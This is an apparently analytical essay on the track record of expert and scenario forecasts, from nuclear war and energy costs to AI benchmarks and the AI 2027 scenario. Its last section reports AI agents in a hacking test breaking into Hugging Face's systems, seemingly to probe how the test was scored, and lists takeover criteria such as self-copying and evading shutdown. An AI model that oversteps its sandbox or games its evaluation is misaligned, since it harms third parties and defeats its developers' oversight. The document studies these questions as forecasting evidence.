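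The LEAP experts' median probability of a catastrophe under rapid progress was 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. By the same arithmetic, if the annual risk never changed, 1% by 2030 would grow to roughly 5% or 6% by 2050. The medians therefore imply that the annual risk stays about the same or falls a little, even though the most dangerous abilities in the scenario would arrive only around 2030. The experts may expect society to adapt, or they may have anchored on their first answer and adjusted too little, as Tetlock's forecasters did.

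### One war would have changed the ranking

In 1997, Tetlock also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, and the other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. A single use between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average Brier score of 0.85 over the two periods and the non-specialists 0.73 (lower is better).

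The absence of a war does not tell us much about the true risk. Even if the risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no war in 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues similarly argue that the true risk could have been 5% a year, or a billion times smaller, and history would look the same.

People's general beliefs explained much of the variation in these answers. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities of war, and the link grew stronger the further ahead they looked. Yet their views on deterrence had no connection with their forecasts of which countries would get the bomb. Forecasters could reason about proliferation from known weapons programmes, but with no cases of nuclear war since 1945, they had to rely more on a general theory of how the world works to predict one. Specialists and non-specialists gave almost the same average probability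 of war for the 50 years to 2047, 29% and 30%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help in choosing between their forecasts.

### Old technology forecasts are hard to score

Forecasts about technology ought to be a closer guide to AI, and people have published them for decades. Luke Muehlhauser tried to learn from them in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019). His main finding, quoted in the forum post *How feasible is long range forecasting*, was that it is difficult to learn much of value from them. Many are too vague to judge. Others are precise, but the information needed to check them is hard to find. Open Philanthropy notes that a government agency may reliably measure something when a forecast is made but have stopped by the time it comes due. This could easily happen with AI benchmarks, which researchers often abandon after a year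 or two.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast was about 4% too high for total population, which seems impressive over 20 years, but about an eighth too high for growth since 1975. Because it gave no range or probability, we can't tell whether the forecaster would have considered it a success. Anyone scoring such forecasts today has to choose how much error to allow, and the hit rate depends on that choice.

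Vagueness also makes it easy to select evidence, whether by quoting the worst old predictions to show that experts are hopeless or by interpreting a favorite futurist's vague ones generously. The most useful records of technology forecasting therefore come from studies that compare many numerical forecasts with measured outcomes, and the best of these are about energy.

### Energy costs fell faster than experts expected

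Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared cost forecasts for six energy technologies, made at most ten years ahead, with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, and others from statistical models fitted only to data available at the time. One family of models used a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. The other used Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

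Each forecast included a range that should contain the real cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the research institutes involved, reports that the models' central estimates were also closer to the actual average cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods' central forecasts for 2019 were too high for five of the six technologies.

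Six technologies are too few to show that models are always better, and Meng and colleagues warn against that conclusion. The technologies also belong to one sector and share many influences, such as government support for clean energy, so one unexpected change could make most of the forecasts wrong together. A model that extends a past trend does not account for a later policy that speeds it up, and Meng and colleagues think unexpected changes like this explain why even the models were too pessimistic.

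The experts were also overconfident. Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies and found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same weakness in earlier reviews, where outcomes too often fell outside the experts' ranges. A wide range can still help a planner when the central estimate is wrong, but these experts were often wrong about the direction of the surprise and also underestimated how large it could be.

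Wind power is a good example because researchers surveyed experts twice. In 2015, 163 experts predicted that costs would fall faster than official models did, according to Greentech Media's *Wind Experts Think Prices Will Fall Faster Than Official Models Predict*. Over the next five years, costs fell far faster than even the experts had expected. Beiter, Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020, and their *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs* reports that the experts' new cost forecasts for 2050 were half the old ones. Nobody knows yet whether the new forecasts are better, but the size of the revision shows that the 2015 forecasts for 2050 were much less certain than they looked.

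Forecasts of battery prices were also too high. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which on the whole pointed to a battery price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024. The individual forecasts varied widely, so some experts must have come closer.

One possible reason for these errors is that forecasters predict slow change in order to seem sensible. The news site Quartz quotes an energy analyst, Gambhir, who says that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in costs within ten years, even though solar power has already had one. The trade publication pv magazine describes a similar habit among firms that forecast global solar installations. BloombergNEF's forecasts from the first quarter of each year have averaged about 10% below the actual amount since 2011,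 although it could have corrected the error every year.

The cost studies don't show that experts always underestimate technology, because they can include only technologies built in large enough numbers to have a measured cost. This leaves out many that disappointed everyone. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* calls the forecasts of MIT's magazine *Technology Review* poor, and suggests that the magazine probably overemphasized scientific advances as the source of new technology. The article recommends watching which technologies are already improving rapidly, as computer chips did for decades.

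Larger historical tests also support using measured trends. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, using only data up to a past date to forecast what came next (hindcasting). Wright's law gave the best forecasts. This is good evidence for forecasting from cost trends, but costs are unusually easy to measure and compare over decades.

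Experts may do better if they are asked about a technology's characteristics instead of its future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2024) describes a survey that asked experts how complex each component of a technology is and how much builders must adapt it to each site. The researchers then used past data to turn the answers into a rate of cost reduction. When they checked the method against the history of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. They already knew how these technologies had turned out, so a test on future costs would be more convincing. A comparable survey on AI would ask specialists about things they can observe, such as how often monitors catch a model's bad behaviour, but nobody has decades of data for turning such answers into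 a probability that people will lose control of AI.

### Equity analysts' bull and bear cases

The closest test of scenarios themselves comes from finance. To avoid the false precision of a single number, the investment bank Morgan Stanley has since 2007 required its analysts to publish three values for each share they cover: an optimistic "bull" value, a pessimistic "bear" value and a "base" value in between. The analysts also give a 12-month target price. Researchers can measure the spread of the scenarios by dividing the gap between the bull and bear values by their average. In an example from Joos, a bull value of $190 and a bear value of $95 give a spread of 95 ÷ 142.5, or 67%.

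Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan (2016) found in *Can Analysts Assess Fundamental Risk and Valuation Uncertainty* that when analysts put their scenarios further apart, their long-run valuations had larger errors. When analysts saw more room for a valuation to move in one direction than the other, that gave some indication of which way the large errors would go. In another version of the study's summary, the researchers report that analysts' risk assessments became more predictive after the financial crisis, perhaps because the crisis had made them more aware of dangers that affect many companies at once.

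Chen, Li and Yang (2025), in *Subjective Expectations for Variance and Skewness*, a working paper, reproduced these results and added new tests. They used 22,162 Morgan Stanley reports on 1,537 companies from 2007 to 2016. The analysts didn't state probabilities for their scenarios, so Chen and colleagues inferred them. They assumed that the share would end the year at either the bull price or the bear price, and found the probability p that makes the average equal the analyst's target:

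p × bull + (1 − p) × bear = target

With a bull case of $190, a bear case of $95 and a target of $150, the implied probability of the bull case, p, is (150 − 95) ÷ 95, or about 58%. Chen and colleagues could then calculate how much each analyst implicitly expected the price to vary, and compare that with what happened over the next year.

On average, the analysts were almost exactly right about how much yearly returns would vary, with a mean implied variance of 0.178 against an actual mean of 0.186. But they exaggerated the differences between companies. If one company's implied variance was 0.10 higher than another's, its actual variance was on average only about 0.045 higher. Much of the analysts' information was also available from option prices and each share's past variation. Once Chen and colleagues took account of these, the difference of 0.045 shrank to less than 0.01, though it remained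 statistically significant.

The bear cases also helped to predict crashes, which Chen and colleagues defined as falls of more than 20% within a year. When the implied crash probability was one standard deviation higher, the predicted chance of a crash was 4.4 percentage points higher. After accounting for option prices and other known warning signs, the difference shrank to 1.2 points. The scenarios therefore contained real information about crash risk, but added little to what those other indicators already showed.

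The weights are less trustworthy than the spread. The formula ignores the base case, and a share can end the year at any price, so p is a device for calculation and may not match what any analyst believed. The value of p also depends on the target price, and Piotroski and Joos, in *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, found that where analysts place their target between the two extremes reflects behavioural factors as well as risk. Chen and colleagues note that, in earlier research, the shares for which analysts expected the highest returns tended to do worse afterwards. Analysts therefore judged how uncertain a price was quite well, but were poor at predicting which way it would go.

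### Which record is closest to a forecast for 2030?

*Expert Political Judgment* is the closest match in format and horizon. Its experts divided their points among three outcomes up to five years ahead, as analysts do when they weight slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Equal weights are therefore a serious alternative for any set of AI scenarios, and forecasters would need a good record to justify moving far from them. This applies only if the scenarios are similarly broad, as Tetlock's were.

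LEAP's question about whether a Western government will restrict the release of an AI system by 2030 also closely resembles Tetlock's questions about policy changes, where experts had trouble beating forecasts based simply on how often such changes had happened before. Restrictions of this kind on AI have almost no precedent, so there is no good baseline for judging the 50% from LEAP's experts.

Past forecasts of energy costs are a better guide to predicting the speed of technical progress. Like AI capabilities, energy costs improved through heavy investment and followed measurable trends. Experts typically expected too little change and gave ranges that were too narrow, so a forecaster of AI capabilities should start from a measured trend and then widen the range. The comparison is weaker for AI's effects on society, since even a correct forecast of solar costs can't be used to predict how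 quickly governments will approve new power lines.

The equity analysts resemble AI forecasters mainly in how they present uncertainty. They wrote scenarios for hundreds of companies, saw the results within a year, and could make revisions in their next report, which came about every two and a half months on average. That practice may be why the gap between their scenarios was informative. People who write AI scenarios for 2030 get one outcome, after several years, and the gap between their best and worst cases may reflect only what makes an interesting set of stories.

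The question of whether we will lose control of AI has most in common with the 1997 question about nuclear war. Forecasters have no past cases to count, their general theories strongly influence their answers, and those who give low probabilities will look better every year that the event doesn't happen. The nuclear specialists had shown skill at predicting which countries would get the bomb, but we can't infer from that whether their 11% or the non-specialists' 18% was closer to the true risk of war. Similarly, an AI forecaster can have an excellent record on benchmark scores and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of a catastrophe.

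## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Researchers can now score some forecasts about AI, mostly ones made one to three years ahead. In surveys, experts and superforecasters have generally predicted too little progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. But the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted too much progress, and forecasts of AI's effects on society have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

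### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
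|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly these numbers count against the forecasters depends on how closely the four results are linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But better language models helped with all four, so the table may record one big surprise rather than four. If a single advance drove all four, the chance of them all happening could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for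 the experts.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which brought them closer to the truth on AI but took them further from it on climate. This probably explains part of why the two groups' overall accuracy was similar. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so forecasters don't underestimate every technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

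Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, where these rules are hard to beat. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

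An invented example shows how a group's median forecast can be more accurate than a simple rule even when most of its members are less accurate. Suppose a quantity stands at 100, five people forecast 90, 97, 105, 112 and 125, and the outcome is 104. A rule that predicts no change is off by 4. The individuals are off by 10.2 on average, and only one of them does better than the rule. Their median, 105, is off by 1 because the forecasts that were too high and too low cancel out.

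If the outcome is 130 instead, every forecast is too low. The individual forecasts are off by 24.2 on average and the median by 25, so taking the median doesn't help. The median removes scatter among the forecasts but not an error they all share. The AI questions resembled this second case.

Forecasters had made the same error before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, started a contest to predict benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both AI experts and superforecasters predicted too little progress, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did.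 It is therefore clearer that both groups underestimated progress than which group was further off.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who already expected rapid progress forecast 2025 benchmark results more accurately. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year, and analysed the results with the research institute Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome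 as bad as human extinction.

| Question | Level when people made forecasts | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
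| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two benchmarks have a second starting score because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores because these would invite scrutiny. Others ignored the existing trend and reasoned only that the test sounded difficult.

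Some of these comparisons are less exact than they look. Most of OSWorld's tasks changed in July 2025, so the final score comes from a largely different test. OpenAI itself measured the 24% starting score on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI, which measured the final score, found that o3 scored no more than about 19%.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. It grew nearly fivefold in a year, while the median forecaster expected it to grow about 3.4-fold. The survey's starting figure was out of date because the OpenAI part came from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Growing 3.4-fold from there would have given $22 billion, so the old figure explains less than half of the forecasting error. Public concern rose much less than forecasters expected. Some of those with the highest forecasts had expected job losses and safety worries to increase it.

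Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, close to the 80% expected from good calibration. For revenue, only 58% did. These percentages are only limited evidence of calibration, because all the ranges for one question depend on the same outcome. Fewer than 40% of those who answered each question gave a usable range.

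Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results could not settle which group was right about 2030, because a person can expect high benchmark scores and still doubt that they bring us close to general intelligence.

### Forecasts written as stories

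A story about the future can contain dozens of predictions but usually gives no probabilities. Anyone scoring it later has to decide which sentences count as predictions and how accurate each one was.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author on *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the first three years.

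| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of Kokotajlo's predictions that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. He correctly predicted roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. He was wrong that chatbots' rapid user growth would end that year, and that the industry would build lots of new chip factories. The grader thought his technical predictions were generally better than those about society, and that he had underestimated how capable AI would become.

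An outsider did this grading, but took only about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Another co-author, Scott Alexander, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, while the story predicted mid-2024. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. The predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not appear on schedule.

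*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It found that by early 2026 the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of theiscenario's pace, so ten months of progress in the scenario took about 15 months in reality. If that continued, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected it somewhat later still, because it thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

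The 65% combines very different results. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, hardly above the starting point of 72%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

The result also depends on how the predictions are combined. The authors averaged over categories of predictions because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and they did not want that subject to dominate. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%. The authors' choice is reasonable, but someone who used the individual predictions could report that the story was nearly on schedule.

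A mistake in the original graph caused a similar problem. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon for coding tasks was growing at 66% of the pace predicted by the original curve, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a corrected curve from the same forecasting model.

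The category for how much AI speeds up software research scored only 17%. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how useful AI had been at the start. According to the same exchange, the 80% score for company finances hid a success, because it averaged revenue, which was ahead of the story, with valuations, which were behind.

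By July 2026 the AI Futures Project thought 75% was closer to the true pace. The newer grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, so part of the improvement may come from grading different predictions.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions can hide failures unintentionally, especially when the predictions are vague. The AI Futures Project judged most of its descriptions of 2025 to be roughly right, often in phrases such as "seems fairly accurate". *AI 2027* predicted that deployed chatbots would no longer misbehave as shockingly as some had in 2023 and 2024, which was hard to grade. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote to the prediction had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, but Grok's outburst was partly provoked and partly spontaneous, so the project left the verdict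 open. To its credit, the project published every number in a spreadsheet, disclosed the alternative averages, and chose a headline figure that made its scenario look worse.

Even when outsiders score a forecast, the result depends on their judgement. In April 2026 the *AI 2027 Tracker* listed 53 predictions, of which 27 were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. The success rate is 51% if all the predictions are counted, but 87% if the last two groups are excluded. The tracker also found that some dangers had arrived before the abilities that were supposed to produce them. For example, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, about a year before the equivalent event in the AI 2027 scenario.

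These grades don't measure the authors' calibration, because they did not present every detail as what they thought most likely. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland describes a trade-off between being probably right and being specific enough to be useful. The story's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, so progress at 65% of the story's pace did not greatly surprise either of them by then.

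Other long-running forecasts have mixed records too. The annual State of AI Report grades its own year-ahead predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That 48% hit rate could be excellent for bold predictions or poor for safe ones, and readers cannot tell which because the predictions came without probabilities. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the eight main predictions of a 2024 essay that forecast artificial general intelligence by 2027. Three were on track, four were still open or too early to judge, and one, that freely available models would fade, was clearly wrong.

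### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Some forecasts for the end of 2026 came true months early. In late 2025, the median expert in the LEAP survey predicted that AI's best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, almost five years earlier than the median forecast.

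A commenter on the article pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The difference between 14% and 33% is therefore about three problems, and one lucky or well-prepared model could account for much of it. The forecast was still far too low, since the question was about the best single score.

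LEAP's forecasts of time horizons missed by less. In April and May 2026, its panel predicted the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That doubled the record, and the experts' median would be right only if the record grew by another 10% in the remaining seven months.

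The experts' longer forecast looks cautious for the same reason. They gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the superforecasters' median was 2028. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, so the experts' date implies roughly three years per doubling.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten forecasts that its author made in mid-January, two for each of five kinds of ability. For each kind, the author gave AI about an 80% chance of managing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. By 13 August, AI had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad, finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old might, and probably become able to make a simple visual novel. It had not clearly organised a child's birthday party, and it was close to making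 a coherent four-minute video.

Among the harder tasks, AI had clearly not planned a wedding, but it had come close to writing a paper for a top mathematics journal. It had resolved more than a dozen open conjectures or questions, though people doubted that it could explain the work well enough to write the paper alone. The author concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected.

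The count does not show that the forecasts were too low. Suppose that AI had the same chance of managing a given task in each month until it succeeded. A task with an 80% chance of success by the end of December would then have about a 62% chance by mid-August, and one with a 20% chance would have about 13%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore expect AI to have managed about three of the five easier tasks and fewer than one of the five harder ones by then. The author counted three easier tasks and, grading generously, one harder task. The impression that AI progressed faster than forecast may still be right, because AI improves during the year and most successes should come late in it, but ten forecasts graded by the person who made them can't establish that.

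*AI 2027* also makes predictions for the end of 2026, including $55 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI company. According to the exchange at Second Thoughts, revenue was further ahead of the scenario's forecast than it had been in the first grading.

### Dates that keep moving

Forecasts of when AI will match people at nearly everything can't be scored until it happens, but revisions show how forecasters respond to news. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected machines to outperform people at every task 13 years earlier than those in its 2022 survey did. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows named forecasters and the Metaculus community from 2023 to April 2026. Until 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved them later, including Metaculus, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.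 Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

A run of revisions in one direction would be more worrying than these reversals, even though the reversals look indecisive. If a forecaster gives 30% today and thinks next year's evidence is equally likely to leave the estimate at 30% or raise it to 50%, the estimate should already be 40%. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision haven't used all the information they have. FutureSearch's author admits to feeling able to predict the direction of the next revision.

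LEAP's panel revised its forecasts less sharply. In 2025 and again nine months later, participants estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Because the superforecasters raised their estimate more, the two groups now largely agree.

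Changing a single number can greatly change a forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, using comparisons such as the power of the human brain, and calculated that developers could probably afford it around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that she was right about most of the important assumptions but that her date was about 20 years too late. Nobody yet knows the true date, so this judgement compares her forecast with newer ones.

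According to the retrospective, as quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make computing power about 30% more productive each year, whereas the later estimate was 200%. A thousandfold improvement takes 26 years at 30% a year, but just over six at 200%, which triples productivity annually. Cotra had said she was least sure about this part of her model. Her estimate relied mainly on one paper about an easy image-recognition task, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements.

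### Would a correction help?

Most of the survey errors about capabilities were underestimates. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Only AI company leaders mostly overestimated progress, and only slightly. Todd says that expecting the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have worked well.

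Individuals have also overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as mostly false. It also records a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, but none did. Such examples show that people both overestimate and underestimate progress, but not how common each error is, because people remember and collect the striking ones.

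The evidence about social effects is more mixed. Forecasters overestimated public concern and propaganda but predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. This may be because customers pay for a useful ability quite quickly, while voters and propagandists respond to many other things, but three cases are too few to test that explanation.

A simple correction would have had limited success even on benchmarks. In the AI Digest survey, scores rose from their starting points by an average of about 19% more than the median forecaster expected. If forecasters had raised every predicted gain by a fifth to account for this, their forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld would have improved, but those for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath would have worsened. Scores also can't rise above 100%, so a correction based on years of rapid gains will overshoot as a test approaches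 its maximum.

Forecasters can also overcorrect after a surprise. On FrontierMath, the median forecast from before the o3 announcement was about 30% too low, while the median afterwards was about 10% too high. The later forecasts were more accurate, but raising them further would have made them worse.

The right correction therefore depends on the forecaster. LEAP's median expert has underestimated progress on both coding and task length, so readers have good reason to expect more progress on similar measures than that expert predicts. *AI 2027* has already slowed its scenario in light of the evidence, so raising its estimates to correct for other people's caution would make little sense. Planned Obsolescence warns against mechanically raising the probability of extreme outcomes because easier milestones came early. It chose its milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and such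 tasks tend to be easier for AI.

The same caution applies to estimates of catastrophe. In the invented example from the first section, the total risk over three rates of progress was 0.68%. A forecaster who learns from the benchmark record might move 0.1 of the weight from slow to rapid progress, which raises the total to 0.87%. But that record gives no reason to also raise the 2% risk assumed under rapid progress, and in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to participants' views on long-term risk.

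## Can forecasts of misalignment and catastrophe be checked?

Only a few forecasts about dangerous AI have come due, and most of them concern what AI systems can do rather than whether they do what people want. Forecasts of catastrophe are also hard to check because the world would almost certainly look the same in 2030 whether the risk was 1% or 0.08%.

### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest survey of predictions for 2025 included four questions about risk. Respondents estimated the chance that each of OpenAI's ratings under its Preparedness Framework would rise by the end of the year. OpenAI used a scale of low, medium, high and critical to rate how dangerous its models could be before it added safeguards.

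| Risk | Rise in question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Happened |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Happened |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI abolished the category |

On the yes-or-no Brier score, the three forecasts with an outcome average 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, and the score depends heavily on the biological question, whose outcome is open to dispute. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, and a month later Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, expected to record that question as ambiguous because the new framework tracked biological risks differently. Epoch AI eventually counted it as a rise and thought that GPT-5.2 had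 met the old standard. Without that question, the average is 0.14, which is quite good.

A model could earn the high rating by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a threat. Many respondents doubted that models would invent new threats, and Epoch AI knows of no case where one has. But these respondents also wrongly expected models to be of little use to beginners. By May 2025 OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The nine people who answered Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) did slightly better, with a forecast of 40%.

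Epoch AI also points to a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biology. The study suggests that the survey's respondents were not the only people to make this kind of error. Both groups underestimated what AI could do, as people also did with benchmarks. But a model that could help someone make a weapon may still refuse, as its developers intend, so these results don't show whether forecasters also underestimate misalignment.

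OpenAI also decided the outcomes itself, so forecasting its ratings partly meant forecasting how the company would behave. As on Cybench, some respondents gave low forecasts because they expected underreporting.

Nobody seems to have published a scored set of forecasts about deception, reward hacking or loss of control. *AI 2027* comes closest with its prediction that chatbots would misbehave less shockingly than before, but its authors could not decide whether that had happened.

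### Was the Hugging Face break-in misalignment?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. If alignment means doing what the developers intend, the agents were misaligned, because OpenAI did not intend them to attack another company. But OpenAI had set them a hacking task, and the barriers around the test failed, so one could also call the break-in a testing accident.

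Whether the break-in confirms an earlier forecast depends on the criterion used. Two of the criteria below come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2023), a study in which people with opposing views on AI risk looked for events that would change their minds.

| Source | What has to happen | Does the break-in count? |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | AI pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones and causes catastrophic harm | Arguably misalignment, but not a catastrophe |
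| Government Office for Science, "Take-Off" | Progress accelerates sharply and misaligned systems pose severe risks | It fits part of the description |
| LEAP | An AI-driven event causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | No |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, on replication | An evaluator concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Not by itself |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, on shutdown | A developer tries to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | Disputable |

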